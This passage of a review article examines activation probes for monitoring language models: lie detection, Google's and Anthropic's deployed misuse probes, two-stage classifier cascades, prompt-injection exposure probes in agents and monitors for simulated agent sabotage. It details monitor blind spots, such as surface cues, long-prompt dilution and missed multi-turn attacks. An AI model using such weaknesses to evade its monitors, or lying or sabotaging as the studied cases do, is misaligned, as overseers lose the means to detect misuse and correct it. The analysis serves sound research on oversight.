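The probe also did not clearly outperform a simpler method, in which the researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the axial probe. A detector based on probabilities had done badly in Cooney's study, so the better results here may be partly due to the choice of cases or the follow-up question, as well as to the new probes.

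The linear probes had mixed results in other tests. On questions that are politically sensitive in China, they separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The true and false answers make different claims, so this test does not control for wording. In another test, a hint led models to change answers that they had previously given ten times out of ten, and the models were then asked whether they would have answered the same way without help. The axial probe consistently outperformed the linear probes here. On simulated sabotage by AI agents, the two types of probe usually performed similarly on larger models, but on Kimi K3 the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98.

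## Probes in deployed monitoring systems

Google and Anthropic both use probes to watch for misuse of their chatbots. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind Google's probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both papers adapt ideas from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025), which studied probes on an open model and existing datasets rather than with live users.

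| | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Training data | Synthetic prompts from GPT-4o | Short prompts and synthetic conversations, partly labelled by security experts | Synthetic exchanges, scored by another classifier |
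| Activations | One layer of Llama-3.3-70B | One middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Every layer of the guarded Claude model |
| Linear? | The simplest version is, the preferred one is not | No | Yes |
| Cost | About a millionth of a medium-sized text classifier | Under 1/10,000 of a language model used as a classifier | Probe and text classifier together: about 1/40 of an earlier text classifier run on everything |
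| False alarms | Threshold set at 1%, which catches 43% of positives | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | 5.5% of traffic sent for a second check, 0.05% refused |

Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations they use. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

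The high-stakes probe shows how hard it is to keep surface cues out of training data. GPT-4o's first prompts relied too much on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues had it describe varied situations first and then write prompts for each. They also used a word-counting classifier to remove prompts whose vocabulary revealed the label. The resulting probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use. But the preferred probe still classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

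### Long conversations

Google's probes have to handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues mostly trained on short prompts and tested whether the probes still worked on long ones. They built the long test prompts by adding whole code repositories to a request.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
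|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe fails because a long prompt dilutes the request, as a long reply can dilute a short lie. Using the highest local average avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely because any one window can trigger an alarm. A 900,000-token prompt contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If the windows were independent, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% for the whole prompt would require a rate of about one in 9 million per window. The linear probe that used running averages caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

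Both linear probes compute a weighted sum of coordinates, so the failure on long attacks came from averaging over the whole prompt, not from linearity. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected (fourth in the table) is not linear. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network, averages the results within each window using learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages. Its success, like the axial probe's, is therefore not evidence for a single direction.

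The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. Users who try to evade detection can also make such probes less reliable.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's probe must judge an exchange before it is finished, although each training label covers the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

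wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm.

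On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifier did, which suggests that it responds partly to scientific topics. Averaging the two detectors' scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's scores did, so the probe apparently uses somewhat different information, though not necessarily a representation of harm.

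### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger classifier

In a two-stage system, a probe screens everything and a slower text classifier checks only what the probe passes on. Suppose the probe passes on a share t₁ of harmful exchanges and f₁ of harmless ones, and the text classifier then flags shares t₂ and f₂ of those it receives. The whole system has

share of harmful exchanges caught = t₁ × t₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

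cost per exchange = probe cost + share passed on × classifier cost

In Anthropic's system, the probe flags about 55,000 of every million exchanges for a further check, and the system refuses about 500. More than 99% of the flags therefore lead to no refusal. A false flag usually leads only to one extra check, which makes the 5.5% flag rate tolerable. That rate would be too high if every flag blocked a user, especially since harmful requests are rare and most flags would be wrong.

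A probe that partly relies on surface cues can still be useful as a first filter before a more compute-intensive classifier. A probe that flagged every question about dangerous chemistry would be a poor detector of harmful intent, but it could still keep most traffic from reaching the second classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI deliberately uses a topic classifier as a first filter to determine whether content is about biology.

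Surface cues do more damage when they cause misses than when they cause false alarms. If the probe forwards 90% of harmful exchanges to the text classifier, the system can catch at most 90% of them, however good the classifier is. A harmful request without the expected vocabulary may never reach the classifier.

The amount of damage also depends on how the system combines the two detectors. Anthropic's final score for a suspicious exchange is

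0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the refusal threshold were zero, a harmless request with a probe score of 4 would be refused unless the classifier scored it below −4.9. The system that Kramár and colleagues tested accepts requests with low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends only the middle range to a language model. A request that scores very high because of a misleading cue is therefore flagged without a second check. Even so, sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, but the uncertainty ranges were wide.

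### Prompt injection in agents

AI agents read emails, web pages and files written by other people, any of which may contain a prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest material an agent had read contained an injection. They labelled examples by exposure to an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

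The researchers tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in simulated workplaces, banks and similar settings. The probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, system prompts and applications absent from training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer to probe in each model by its score on that same test.

The probes were useful for deciding when to intervene. When a probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning into the model's reasoning. This cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every turn lowered the rate about as much, to 3.6%, but the agent completed only 54% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the warning was inserted only after a detection.

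Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier could pass this kind of test without any activations. Using seven numbers that described the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, it reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers then removed only the injection from each test case. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these clean copies, even in applications they had been trained on. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as the attacks. Adding such cases to the training data and changing the fitting method reduced the two rates to 17% and 11%. The new fitting method alone reduced them only to 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the added data.

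A stricter threshold removed much of the problem. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary material from the training applications, the original probe still caught 79% of the attacks that fooled the agent, compared with 95% for the improved one. In new applications, the original caught 80% and the improved one 82%. Most clean copies fell below these thresholds. These results are direct evidence that a probe can depend heavily on surface cues and still be a useful filter.

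A word-counting classifier trained on the improved data ranked attacks above their clean copies at least as well as the probe did. But its threshold, as is common, transferred poorly to new applications, where it caught only 38% of successful attacks. The probe's advantage therefore came partly from its more stable threshold.

The probes may also partly detect an injection's influence on the coming reply rather than exposure to it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted Dong and colleagues' method to another prompt format and two other models, and AUROC fell to 0.836 on the Qwen model and 0.683 on the Gemma model. On Gemma, it was 0.855 for attacks the model followed but only 0.615 for those it did not, although the training labels did not distinguish between the two.

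Dong and colleagues tried to identify what the probe was detecting by asking each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and comparing the answers with the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match in any model. In two Qwen models, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which harmless material could also contain.

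Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

### Translating activations into text

Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept that somebody chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that produces written explanations of activations without such labels. A monitor built on these explanations could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to train a probe for, but the explanations might also be fluent and wrong.

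Monitors that read only text may become less useful as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In simulated sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes trained on FIBS slightly outperformed monitors that read only the agent's actions, with AUROCs of 98.7% and 97.7% respectively.

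### What live traffic can show

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which tests a system without letting it affect users. The probe passed on only 5.5% of this varied traffic, so it can't have used a shortcut as crude as flagging every question or every command, but the result doesn't rule out that it flagged scientific vocabulary.

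Some of the refusals counted in the 0.05% rate may have been correct, so it is not a false positive rate. It also doesn't show that the probe made the system more selective, because Anthropic's two-stage system without a probe had a lower refusal rate of 0.036%. The probe more clearly reduced computation, to about an eighth of what the system without it needed.

A low refusal rate also doesn't show how many attacks the system misses, so Anthropic paid people to try to defeat it. They found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older system, which had no probe. If the new system had the same failure rate as the older one, and attempts were independent, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one failure about half the time. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement in robustness. The test also measured the whole system, not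 the probe alone.

Live use can show that a probe helps detect misuse at an acceptable computing cost, but not that the probe tracks harmfulness. A probe that responds to topic instead could produce the same savings, with the text classifier correcting most of its errors. Anthropic's paper does not report how many of the live flags were correct, and Google's gives error rates only for prepared test sets. The production probes and their training data are not public, so outside researchers cannot test the probes on matched harmful and harmless requests or compare them with a text-only baseline.
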